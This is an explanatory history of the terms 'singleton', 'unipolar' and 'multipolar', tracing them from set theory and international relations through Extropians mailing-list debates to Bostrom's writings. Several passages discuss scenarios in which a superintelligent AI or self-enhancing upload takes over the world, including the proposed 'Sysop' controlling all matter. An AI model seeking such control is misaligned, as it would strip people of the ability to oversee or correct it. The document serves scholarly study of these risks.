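# Origins of the Terms Singleton, Unipolar and Multipolar in AI Risk Writing

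## What singleton, unipolar and multipolar mean

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the words *singleton*, *unipolar* and *multipolar* to classify possible futures by how many powers end up in charge. In a singleton, or unipolar outcome, one power can decide the future alone because no rival is strong enough to stop it. In a multipolar scenario, several powers remain and must take one another into account, whether they trade, compete, threaten or fight. A "power" may be a state, a company, an alliance or an AI system. These writers care about the number of powers because it changes what they expect to go wrong. The outcome depends almost entirely on the goals of a single power if it alone decides. With several powers, decent goals may not be enough, because rivals acting separately can bring about a result that all of them would have preferred to avoid (a *coordination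 problem*).

These terms draw on some ideas about technology. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A takeoff of a few days might leave the first project without competitors, whereas one of several decades would give others time to catch up. A *brain emulation*, or "upload" in older texts, is a working computer copy of a particular human brain. Because its owner could copy it like any other file, emulation suggests a world of many competing minds, although a single emulation that far surpassed its human original could in principle rule alone.

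### A word from set theory

"Singleton" comes from mathematics, where it means a set with exactly one member, such as {7}. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, applied the word to politics. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level".

In a singleton, the set of agencies with no authority above them has only one member. At present that set has nearly two hundred members, the sovereign states. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart would each reduce it to one. Bostrom allows a singleton to contain any number of independent agents with their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does.

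Later usage leans towards treating a singleton as an AI. *Singleton* is a glossary entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues on LessWrong, an internet forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The entry, last revised in 2020, keeps close to Bostrom's definition, but its first example is an artificial general intelligence (a machine with broadly human abilities) that has gone through runaway self-improvement, whereas Bostrom's is a democratic world republic. The entry adds that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might obliterate it on coming to power. A reader who meets the word there first could easily take it to mean an all-powerful AI, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition.

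### Poles and polarity

"Unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. In that field, a *pole* is a state whose capabilities make it a great power, and *polarity* is the number of such states. Zala (2013), in *Rethinking Polarity for the Twenty-first Century*, follows the usual scheme, in which a system with one pole is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with three or more is multipolar. Some scholars put three-pole systems in a separate "tripolar" category, but Zala treats them as the smallest kind of multipolar system.

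A count of poles leaves out most states, so a system with one pole still contains many others with their own governments, armies and foreign policies. The standard theory assumes *anarchy*, meaning that no authority stands above any state. Scholars dispute how much capability a state needs to be a pole. They also dispute which number of poles best keeps the peace, the question that first made the count interesting.

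Conventional histories describe the international system as multipolar from 1815 to 1945, bipolar from 1946 to 1989 and unipolar from 1990, a reading that Zala reports and goes on to question. Europe before 1914 is the standard example of multipolarity. De Keersmaeker (2015), in *Multipolar Myths and Unipolar Fantasies*, counts at least five great powers in the nineteenth century but warns that they differed a good deal in strength. Two alliances faced each other on the eve of the First World War, but the usual scheme still classes the period as multipolar because it counts states, not alliances.

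The Cold War is the stock example of bipolarity, but people who called it bipolar meant several things at once, which De Keersmaeker separates. Two superpowers were far ahead of every other state. Two blocs had opposed types of society and economy. The contest left little room for neutrality and drew in even culture and personal life. Finally, the two superpowers were running a nuclear arms race against each other. All of these features arose within a few years of 1945, and nearly all had gone by the end of 1991, so during the Cold War people had little need to say which one they meant.

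After the Cold War, American scholars tended to call the world unipolar because only one of the two superpowers was left. Officials in Moscow, Beijing, Paris and Brussels preferred to speak of a multipolar world that already existed or was on its way. De Keersmaeker argues that the Americans were talking about material strength, above all military strength, while their opponents were talking about influence. With the blocs gone, states could line up one way on trade and another way on war, and a French government could decline to follow an American one. Each camp also tended to recommend the kind of system it described. De Keersmaeker recommends dropping polarity terminology altogether, but the debate continues, and *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* describes the question of whether today's system is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar as unsettled.

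### When the polarity words appeared

Writers called the Europe of the Congress of Vienna (1815) "multipolar" only in retrospect, since the polarity terms date from after the Second World War. De Keersmaeker finds politicians, commentators and academics using "bipolarity" from 1945 onwards, decades before it became central to a theory. It was not obvious at the time that there would be two superpowers. William Fox's book *The Super-Powers* (1944), which brought the term "superpower" into political language, assumed there would be three, as Zala notes, quoting the scholar John Ruggie.

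In 1957, the American political scientist Morton Kaplan gave bipolarity a place in formal theory with six models of the international system. Two were bipolar, one "loose" and one "tight". He used names that didn't refer to poles for the model with several great powers, which he called by the older name "balance of power", and for the models closest to a singleton, "universal" and "hierarchical", in which there is essentially one actor.

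By 1964 "bipolar" and "multipolar" were being used as contrasting terms. That year Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that a system with many powers is more stable, and Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued the same of a system with two. Haas (1970) listed the dispute among the field's current controversies and restated Kaplan's position as the view that "multipolar" systems are more stable, which suggests that the new word was by then displacing the old one. Kenneth Waltz's later book, *Theory of International Politics* (1979), set out a theory that scholars call neo-realism, in which international systems differ chiefly in their number of great powers.

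"Unipolar" caught on last. In 1990 most commentators expected the bipolar world to give way to a multipolar one, with Japan and Germany among the new centres. The American columnist Charles Krauthammer disagreed in a lecture in Washington on 18 September of that year, which he adapted for the journal *Foreign Affairs*. Krauthammer (1990) argued in *The Unipolar Moment* that the Gulf crisis had revealed "a single pole of world power", the United States backed by its Western allies.

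Sarı Karademir (2022), in *A Conceptual History*, credits that article with the first use of "unipolarity" as a term. This is a strong claim, since anyone could form the word by analogy with "bipolar". De Keersmaeker more safely credits Krauthammer only with the phrase "the unipolar moment". The word spread quickly. By October 1991, The Christian Science Monitor's *US Geopolitical Windfall* was describing a move "from a bipolar to a unipolar universe".

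Theories of unipolarity came much later than the word. According to Sarı Karademir, neo-realists at first denied that the system was unipolar, because their theory led them to expect other states to combine against the strongest one. They then spent years explaining why this had not happened, and did not treat unipolarity as a structure in its own right until 2009. Even then they had only one example, and the study of unipolarity remained largely the study of American power. So when "singleton" first appeared in debates about future technology in 1998, international relations had a popular word for a world with one dominant power but very little theory about it.

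### Where the two vocabularies meet

In AI writing, "singleton" comes from mathematics, while "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations. Bostrom's 2005 note uses "singleton" and "multipolar" but not "unipolar". In it, he warns of the drawbacks of creating a singleton by force "in a multipolar world where opposing agencies have significant powers". The note's references cover nanotechnology, space colonisation and the evolution of societies but include no scholarly work on polarity, so Bostrom probably took "multipolar" from ordinary political language rather than from Kaplan or Waltz.

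The word "multipolar" also changed its meaning in AI writing. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, another LessWrong glossary entry, Raemon and Dakara define such a scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world, and they trace the idea to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Leo and Pablo (2021) wrote the entry on polarity in the glossary of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. They first give the definitions from international relations, then note that some writers call any scenario with more than one centre of power "multipolar", also citing Bostrom's book.

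The same period of history can have different labels in international relations and in AI risk writing. The Cold War had two poles, so in international relations it was bipolar. No single agent had taken over the world, so by the LessWrong definition it was multipolar. Krauthammer considered the world of 1990 unipolar because only the United States could be a decisive player in any conflict it chose to enter. He also listed Germany, Japan, Britain, France and a declining Soviet Union as second-rank powers, and the United States did not govern any of them. Bostrom expects a singleton to have effective control over matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory throughout its domain. By that standard, Krauthammer's unipolar world was far from a singleton, and in the AI sense it was multipolar.

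A singleton also need not be unipolar. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, but it would leave no separate states for a scholar of polarity to count. The two terms also differ in how long the arrangement is expected to last. Krauthammer thought that powers equal to the United States would emerge in perhaps another generation, which is why he called unipolarity a "moment". Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever. An author who uses "unipolar outcome" as a synonym for "singleton" is therefore claiming much more than Krauthammer meant by "unipolar".

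### The texts in order of date

In AI writing, the record begins with the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological progress. The "singleton thesis" of 1998 was the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called the same claim the "singleton hypothesis" in a 2005 note, which wrote up informal remarks from 2002 and appeared in a journal in 2006. His 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* considers a singleton as a means of controlling evolutionary pressures.

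In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a very fast takeoff, or "foom". *Superintelligence* (2014) included a chapter on multipolar scenarios. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) described a society of competing emulations, and Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) used "multipolar failure" as the name for a kind of catastrophe.

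| Year | Text | Term introduced or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Kaplan's six models | "Bipolar" becomes a formal type of system; a world of several great powers is still a "balance of power" |
| 1964 | Deutsch and Singer | "Multipolar" stands as the counterpart of "bipolar" |
| 1964 | Waltz | "Bipolar" becomes the name of an arrangement worth defending |
| 1979 | Waltz, *Theory of International Politics* | The number of great powers becomes a defining feature of the system |
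| 1990 | Krauthammer | "The unipolar moment" |
| 1998 | Extropians mailing list | "Singleton" in its political sense; "singleton thesis" |
| 2004 | Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution* | "Singleton" as a possible check on evolution |
| 2005 | Bostrom | Full definition of "singleton"; "singleton hypothesis" |
| 2008 | Hanson–Yudkowsky debate | "Foom" |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | "Multipolar scenario"; "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination |
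| 2016 | Hanson, *The Age of Em* | "Em" in place of the older "upload" |
| 2021 | Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* | "Multipolar failure" |

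## The singleton on the Extropians mailing list, 1998 to 2001

Bostrom was already using the word "singleton" in messages to the Extropians list in 1998, before the 2005 note that writers usually cite for it and the 2002 remarks behind that note. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, called the Extropians "a group of transhumanist futurists centered in California". Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. The Extropians also wanted to get rid of governments, so they were unlikely to welcome a single power above everybody.

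In September 1998 members of the list were arguing about the "singularity", the novelist Vernor Vinge's prediction that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own and that nobody could foresee what came afterwards. Hanson recalls in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the list.

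On 8 September, in a message headed *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) corrected Yudkowsky, who had credited him with the idea of a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom supposed that Yudkowsky meant the singleton thesis, which held that "a permanent singleton will form in the non-distant future". He repeated his definition of a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition" and is constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. A singleton could still allow internal competition by choosing to run a "tooth-and-claw ecology" within itself. The singleton hypothesis of 2005 makes a weaker claim, since it sets no date and treats permanence only as a possibility.

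This is the earliest use found so far, but it is unlikely to be the first, because Bostrom wrote "I defined" in the past tense and linked to a "bulky but very unfinished" paper on the subject. Yudkowsky also already knew the idea, though he got it slightly wrong. Any earlier uses are probably in older messages or in drafts of that paper. The word may still have been fairly new, because Bostrom did not use it in his contribution to Hanson's collection, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). He wrote there that he suspected there might not be "multiple independent competing agents" after the singularity.

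In October another member asked how many posthumans would exist by the year 3000. Bostrom answered that there might be "only one on the highest level (a 'singleton')", which could contain vast numbers of minds. The phrase "on the highest level" resembles the wording of his 2005 definition.

### Tracks and attractors

Before the word *singleton* appears in his messages, Bostrom was asking whether history might have only a few possible endings. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom 1997) took up the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why we see no trace of other civilisations. One civilisation might decide against colonising space, but it seemed extraordinary to Bostrom that, among billions of civilisations, not a single nation would ever launch a self-copying probe. He saw one way this could happen, which he called the *strong convergence hypothesis*. If every advanced civilisation builds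 superintelligent machines that strongly influence its government, and there is some sound reason not to colonise indiscriminately, then every machine would discover that reason and every civilisation would hold back.

Later in the essay he separated several versions of the idea. The plain *convergence hypothesis* is that civilisations move towards the same final state wherever they start. The *divergent track hypothesis* is that there are a few final states, and a civilisation ends up in one of them. In his example, which he admitted was "somewhat ludicrous", every civilisation like ours develops one of two religions, A or B. That religion uses drugs and implanted electrodes to keep its members and gain converts, takes over the Earth, and then fills the cosmos with giant centrifuges spinning trillions of inscriptions in praise of its god.

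The *track hypothesis* allows for either one track or a small number. Bostrom argued for it on the grounds that human power is growing. Better technology lets people make the world match their desires, and it will also let them change those desires to match their higher-order desires (desires about what to desire). If the most influential agents share only a few highest-level desires, the future can end up in only a few states. In his comments on Vinge, he called each of these states an *attractor*, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever its makers value. The only thing he found implausible about a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches was that anyone would have a motive to build it.

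The argument does not address what happens when influential agents want different things. They might bargain or divide the universe between them, in which case no single value would prevail throughout it. The track hypothesis also differs from the singleton thesis, which concerns how many powers shape the future rather than which values do. Bostrom last revised the essay on 19 September 1998, eleven days after his message about the singleton, but did not add the word "singleton" to it.

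### Burning the cosmic commons

In his messages that autumn, Bostrom explained the singleton partly by describing its opposite, a scenario from Hanson's paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In it, Hanson asked how colonists would behave once a wave of interstellar settlement had been spreading for a very long time. He had announced the paper on the list on 17 March 1998, and in the July version he thanked Bostrom, Sandberg and McCluskey, among others, for their comments.

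In the model, space is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Colonies differ in their values and make their own decisions. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.

Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. At the front of the wave, where every oasis is still empty, a colony founds on average

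*G* = *N*/*A*

new colonies. If each journey covers a distance *x*, and a time *T* passes between one landing and the next, the wave advances at a speed of *x*/*T*. A colony that stays longer at its oasis can afford more seeds, but it also increases *T*.

If the colonists in front are multiplying (*G* > 1), some of them could leave a little sooner with fewer seeds and still keep up their numbers. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This would repeat until the leaders had no growth to spare, so the front settles only at the highest speed compatible with *G* = 1. At that speed, an average of one seed per colony survives to found another, so a colony that launches a thousand seeds loses about 999.

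Colonists who prefer a slower life fall behind, so the front consists of those who keep up, whether or not they enjoy living like this. Hanson called this a *selection effect*, and it let him predict behaviour without knowing anything about the colonists' biology or culture.

By the same reasoning, harder seeds are far more valuable. If the risk of destruction is constant over each unit of distance, doubling a seed's hardness reduces *A* to its square root. A million seeds of double hardness are then as good as a trillion plain ones, and so are a thousand seeds twice as hard again.

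Most of the colonised universe eventually lies far behind the front. Colonists there still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. They use up whatever supports rapid growth and leave whatever takes too long to yield a benefit, which may include most starlight, the mass of stars, and clouds of gas and dust. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the "easy kindling" and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He thought such a wave might already have passed our part of the galaxy, which would explain why so much matter and energy nearby looks unused.

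Wei Dai, another member of the list, asked whether colonists could police one another. Hanson replied that colonists without property rights already travel at the highest sustainable speed, so any effective rights would slow the wave down. The effort needed to catch someone who slipped ahead would then grow roughly exponentially with the lead. When Dai suggested that large regions might compete only at their borders, leaving their interiors relatively untouched, Hanson doubted that this would last long but conceded that it would take a model to find out.

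Hanson was open about how much the paper's argument depended on its assumptions. He listed property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies as future work. Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions a different assumption. If colonists travel very long distances in one step, settlement takes few generations, and selection has less time to work.

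In 2005 Bostrom cited Hanson's model as predicting what would happen "in the absence of a singleton". That goes a little beyond Hanson's paper, which assumes a lack of enforceable property rights. The two conditions may be nearly the same in practice, since a body able to enforce claims among colonists travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light would have to be very powerful. But Hanson had not shown that only a single power could enforce them.

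### Noncoercive world government

On 22 November 1998 Bostrom told the list that he was "still looking for a really good definition" of a singleton. He said it might have a single mind or contain many independent ones, including human minds. The concept had more to do with "global efficiency", and his example of what it excluded was Hanson's race to colonise space, which would be globally wasteful. The hypothesis left open what a singleton would be efficient at. A singleton's goal might be to let humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion.

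Efficiency doesn't fit well with the definition Bostrom had given in September. A power without competitors could waste everything it owned, since only physics and its own standards constrain it. It would, however, avoid the waste that comes from rivalry, such as launching a thousand seeds to found one colony because a neighbour would otherwise get there first. By 2005 Bostrom had replaced efficiency in his explanation of the concept with the ability to solve coordination problems, which is closer to what Hanson's example illustrates.

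Bostrom also wrote that the question mattered to him because he thought several futures might be possible and human choices made before the singularity might decide between them. Yudkowsky, by Bostrom's account, believed that whatever came after the singularity could take care of itself.

A week later Peter McCluskey, another member, proposed the name "Noncoercive world government" for what Bostrom had described. He added that the words sounded odd together, and that this probably reflected how hard it would be to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires. To a libertarian, a government is noncoercive only if people can refuse it, which they can't do if it has no rivals.

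Bostrom replied the same day that freedom from coercion did not mean having every desire satisfied. If people existed as uploads, he argued, a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or rob one another, or for one group to stop another by force from forming a voluntary community. Such a world would need no police, because nobody could commit these crimes. The reply shows that a singleton could prevent coercion between its inhabitants, but it doesn't fully answer McCluskey's point, because they would still live under rules of nature that someone else had chosen for them.

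### Checks and balances, or a brittle world

In another November message, Bostrom tried to sort the list's members by temperament. He thought Sandberg, Hanson and perhaps Max More, a leading Extropian, believed in "lots of checks and balances in the nature of things", which would always preserve many different strategies. Yudkowsky and other "extreme singularians", and to some extent Bostrom himself, suspected that the posthuman world might be more brittle and could easily fall into one of a few simple, "boring" states.

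Hanson said that this did not capture his opinion well. He was unsure how much complexity would survive in the long term. He based his expectations on continuity, since the world was already very complicated and he foresaw no sudden transition big enough to wipe that complexity away. He also saw a good deal of "legacy capital", older equipment and institutions that give newcomers a reason to stay compatible with what already exists. Evidence of a sudden transition would count against his view, which makes it much easier to test than a belief in natural balance.

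Bostrom's guess about More was fair. In his own comments on Vinge, More had argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines before it could change much. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Michael Nielsen, who also commented, doubted what he called the *Dominant AI Hypothesis*, that AIs would soon dominate every area of life in which human superiority had mattered. Nielsen's hypothesis resembles the idea of a singleton but doesn't require one, since several rival AIs could dominate humanity between them.

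Yudkowsky rephrased the division, saying that posthuman society would be either "maximally complex" or "maximally simple" and that any checks and balances in it would not be the ones we know. He argued that life can evolve only where forces are narrowly balanced, which is why organic life does not arise in the hearts of stars. In his view, creatures that evolve in balanced conditions see a world of competing agents of about equal strength and wrongly assume the whole universe is like that.

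The argument is a good reason to distrust our sense that powers always balance, but a much weaker reason to expect one power to win, because we can infer little about the unseen part of the universe from a biased sample. Hanson's question about sudden transitions was more useful, and he and Yudkowsky debated it publicly ten years later.

### The Sysop

Yudkowsky later championed a detailed scheme for something very like a singleton, called the Sysop Scenario. A "sysop", or system operator, runs a shared computer system and controls what its users can do to it. In the scenario, a superintelligent AI would do the same job for all matter within its reach. People could build and do what they liked, but they could not use their technology against one another.

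In a September 2000 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that the operator could not be human. He thought control over an operating system for matter, a "MatterOS", was too much power for any group of people, including everyone on the planet, because even benevolent humans "are just not that smart". If the system were not itself superintelligent, he argued, somebody would write a superintelligence that would take over. He also saw no hope that programmers could secure a solar system when they could not secure the "sandboxes" meant to contain Java programs.

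Eugene Leitl, a persistent critic on the list, asked how a single AI could settle events light-years apart, and what its scattered parts would do if they disagreed. Yudkowsky answered on 18 September that Leitl was confusing the layout of a computer with the unity of its goals. He no more expected the parts to develop conflicting motives than to come up with different laws of arithmetic. The comparison works as long as every part keeps exactly the same goals. Unlike the laws of arithmetic, though, a goal stored in a machine might change, and a correction would take years to cross interstellar distances.

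Leitl also asked how the AI could possibly compute the best of all worlds. Yudkowsky said he had never proposed that it should. He planned to build a friendly Sysop that preserved individual rights, and a world with such a Sysop was the best he personally could try to create.

The argument resumed on 3 August 2001. Brian Atkins, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, wrote that matter must eventually come under someone's control. He did not want to have to protect himself for ever from everybody who couldn't be trusted with nanotechnology and AI. He asked, "What is the stable state if not Sysop or total death?"

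Sandberg (2001) replied, "Stable states are dead states." He preferred a society that kept growing and changing, in which disasters happened and countermeasures emerged. He thought the Sysop would fail for the same reason as an enlightened despot, who cannot get the accurate information he needs about everybody's preferences. To keep track of a whole society, the AI would have to process about as much information as the society did, and grow whenever anything else became more complex. Either growth would have to stop, or society would use most of its resources to monitor itself.

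Atkins answered later that day that the Sysop need only be as intelligent as the most complex single entity in its domain. Once it had analysed something new, it could store the result and send copies of itself wherever they were needed, with a steady overhead like that of electricity or government. Atkins's estimate is reasonable if the danger comes from individuals, each of whom the Sysop can examine in turn, but Sandberg's is better if the danger comes from how billions of them interact.

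Sandberg also argued that some threats were probably *undecidable*, meaning that no finite computation could establish whether they were dangerous. A Sysop would have to forbid everything it could not check or else let some of these threats through. If one of them overwhelmed the Sysop, people might die because it had kept them from dispersing. Atkins thought the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself and see what it did. That does not answer the objection, because a simulation shows only what a thing has done so far. Sandberg's open society would face the same threats, but some people might be far enough away to survive.

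Atkins understood stability as a layer of basic protections that, like the US Constitution, would prevent certain things without limiting what people built on top of it. A friendly AI would become the Sysop only if it judged this the best course, and it could reverse that decision later. His Sysop was therefore less final than the "permanent singleton" of 1998. Humanity's survival of the nuclear age so far did not reassure him, because six billion individuals might each hold far greater powers in the future.

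Sandberg also worried that the name could let critics say transhumanists wanted "to make a computer to rule the world". Atkins replied that the institute had removed nearly every mention of the Sysop from its website months before and now preferred "Transition Guide". Neither man called the Sysop a singleton in their exchange that day.

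## Bostrom's case for a singleton, 2002 to 2006

In May 2001, three months before Atkins and Sandberg argued over the Sysop, Bostrom circulated a draft essay with a different argument for a single supreme power. The argument concerned evolution. Bostrom did not finish the essay until 2004, but in the meantime he published an outline of the argument as an appendix to a paper on the ways humanity might lose its future.

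### Singletons among the catastrophes

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) covers threats that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. He sorted them into four groups, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a *crunch*, people survive but never reach a "posthuman" stage of greatly enhanced abilities. In a *shriek*, they reach that stage only in a narrow and undesirable form. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

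The word "singleton" occurs only in the appendix, but several disasters in the body of the paper would fit the definition Bostrom gave in 2005. In one crunch, a fundamentalist movement takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to stop progress permanently. The shrieks include a "transcending upload", a copied human mind that improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds everyone else's and then prevents others from doing the same. Others are a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and an intolerant world government founded by whoever chose the first superintelligence's goals. Bostrom thought the shrieks had "substantial probability". Most of the paper therefore treats rule by a single power as a catastrophe, but the appendix presents a singleton as perhaps the only way to prevent catastrophe.

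Bostrom advised states to stop seeking security through their own strength and to build an international system that could prevent arms races, but he did not go as far as recommending a singleton. He thought a powerful nation or coalition should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a state that insisted on developing a technology capable of destroying the biosphere.

### How selection could remove what people value

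Bostrom set out the full argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued against the "Panglossian view" that evolution has led to good things so far and will probably continue to do so. One objection is that the past record may mislead us. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, any observers would still find themselves on one of the other planets, with a long history of success behind them. His main objection is that even reliable progress towards greater complexity might fail to preserve the things people value.

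Bostrom gave two examples. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into modules for arithmetic, language or decision-making. Uploads find it cheaper to hire modules than to use their own faculties, and those who insist on doing their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom did not mind machines replacing biological humans, but he feared that none of the machines would have experiences. In the second example, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious but spend all their time on repetitive labour, because humour, love, games and art no longer help anyone compete.

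Bostrom explained why evolution has not done this to humans and why that might change. Human preferences are not adapted to present conditions. For example, few people donate as much sperm or as many eggs as they could, although doing so would probably maximise their offspring. Humans also reproduce slowly. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood. The population might double within days, faster than any economy could grow, until average income fell close to subsistence. Anyone who then spent resources on something other than competing would be at a serious disadvantage.

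Bostrom had three doubts about whether play and art would survive as signals of ability. People may tell jokes or write poetry partly to show what they can do, as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it. But many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads may reproduce without sex. Auditors could also inspect a mind directly, much as lenders now read bank statements instead of judging borrowers by their watches. And some displays are worth little in themselves, such as the Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth. These points do not rule out the survival of play and art, and Bostrom claimed only that nobody has good grounds for confidence about where evolution will lead.

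Bostrom called beings that keep their consciousness and their pastimes *eudaemonic* agents, from the Greek word for flourishing. They could lose to their competitors by dying out or by holding an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Perfectly enforced property rights might save them from dying out, but Bostrom still regarded the shrinking share as a disaster, because the competitors would take everything that nobody yet owned, as in Hanson's colonisation race. That judgement assumes that a small flourishing population is a poor result if a vast one was possible.

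### Why only a singleton could control evolution

If evolution led in one of these directions, people could either prevent the dangerous competitors from appearing or change the conditions so that eudaemonic agents did best. Bostrom thought the first method would fail. Error-correcting codes could stop random copying mistakes, but learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules would still produce new kinds of mind, and a ban on all of these would freeze society. He also thought some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead.

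That left the second method, in which a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that kept their human faculties. It would not have to favour these minds everywhere, because many other agents would be harmless or even useful. For example, robots that owned property but had no feelings might increase the total wealth available to everyone else.

Bostrom also asked why people who valued eudaemonic life would not pay for it themselves. The competitors might steal from them or get governments to pass unfair laws, and their descendants might stop caring. They would also face a free-rider problem. A million people might want eudaemonic beings to exist in the distant future, but each would see that a single contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else.

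A government could solve these problems at home, but it would then face the same competition abroad. A country that taxed outsourcing would produce less than a rival that did not. In Bostrom's words, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". The country would have to abandon its policy or be displaced, and it might abandon the policy early if it foresaw this. A singleton has no rivals, so being inefficient would not expose it to selection at a higher level.

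The argument assumes that a less productive power cannot protect itself. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. As an example of coordination, Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. For defence, Assadi suggests the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean, who could keep hunting and gathering as long as farming peoples had no ships able to reach them.

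If competition is bound to win without any of the three, their probabilities set a minimum for what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", one that almost nobody would have chosen:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who gives each factor a probability of one half must therefore put the chance of such a future at one in eight or more. The chance of a bad future may differ, because Assadi leaves open how good or bad an unchosen future would be.

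Bostrom claimed that only a singleton could control evolution. Strong coordination is hardly an exception, because he counted "a stable alliance of leading powers" as a singleton, which makes the claim partly true by definition. Strong defence is a real exception, because a well-defended country could keep its own way of life without governing anyone else, though it might still lose the competition for unclaimed resources in space.

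Bostrom also considered what would happen if the competitors went to war. He saw no reason to expect a "neatly bipolar contest" between eudaemonic agents and the rest, since alliances might cut across the two groups. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, and some eudaemonic agents could bargain for a safe place in the winning alliance. But the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom thought it better to create one without the war. "Bipolar" here means only that a fight has two sides. The quotation is from a revision of about 2009 and may not have been in the 2004 essay.

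### A definition that includes a moral code

In his 2005 note *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom wrote that the single agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and that it has effective control over the major features of its domain. His 1998 definition had covered only external competition, so a government at risk of revolution could have qualified under that definition but not under the 2005 one.

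A singleton also must have no independent neighbours. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton, without itself changing, if a colony on Mars declared independence. The universe could still contain many singletons if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

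Besides republics, dictatorships and superintelligent machines, Bostrom described two singletons that have no ruler. One could arise if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. Those values, together with everyone who held them, would be an "agency" in his broad sense. The other would be a moral code whose followers must treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people followed the code and could check who else did, outsiders would have a selfish reason to join. If the code then produced coordinated, goal-directed behaviour worldwide, it would be a singleton.

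Even a machine singleton might be nearly invisible to its inhabitants, keeping them safe and otherwise leaving them alone. Bostrom warned against assuming that every singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and meddlesome just because large human bureaucracies often are.

Although these examples vary widely, Bostrom argued that all singletons share "one essential property", the ability to solve global coordination problems. He thought a common term was useful because intelligent species with this ability might develop very differently in the long run from species without it.

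The answer fits the moral code well, because Bostrom counted a code as a singleton only if it actually coordinated people. It fits shared values less well, because people who all valued their own wealth above all else would have the same values and still fight over the same things. Assadi points out that even people with a common unselfish goal may find it hard to share information or organise their work. Shared values therefore produce a singleton only if people can also act on them together and deal with anyone who abandons them.

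A later glossary entry on the EA Forum requires humanity to behave "roughly like a coherent agent". That is stricter than Bostrom's test, since a government may be able to solve a problem and choose not to. Bostrom's singletons share an ability rather than a form of government, which matters when people argue about whether a singleton would be good. All of them can stop an arms race, but the risk of a tyrant's whims applies to a machine dictator and hardly at all to a moral code with nobody in charge.

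### Four problems to solve

Bostrom listed four problems that a singleton could solve and that many independent powers might not. One is dangerous arms races, which are costly even if they never lead to war. In 2002 he had cited the physicist Mark Gubrud's argument that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, would make such races worse than the nuclear arms race, because each side would have strong reasons to keep adding weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. The other problems include a race to colonise space that uses up its shared resources, and the evolutionary danger he had described in 2004.

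The third is extreme inequality. A state, an elite group or even one person might gain a "decisive technological advantage", perhaps through superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Bostrom admitted that the winner might then form a singleton, but argued that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

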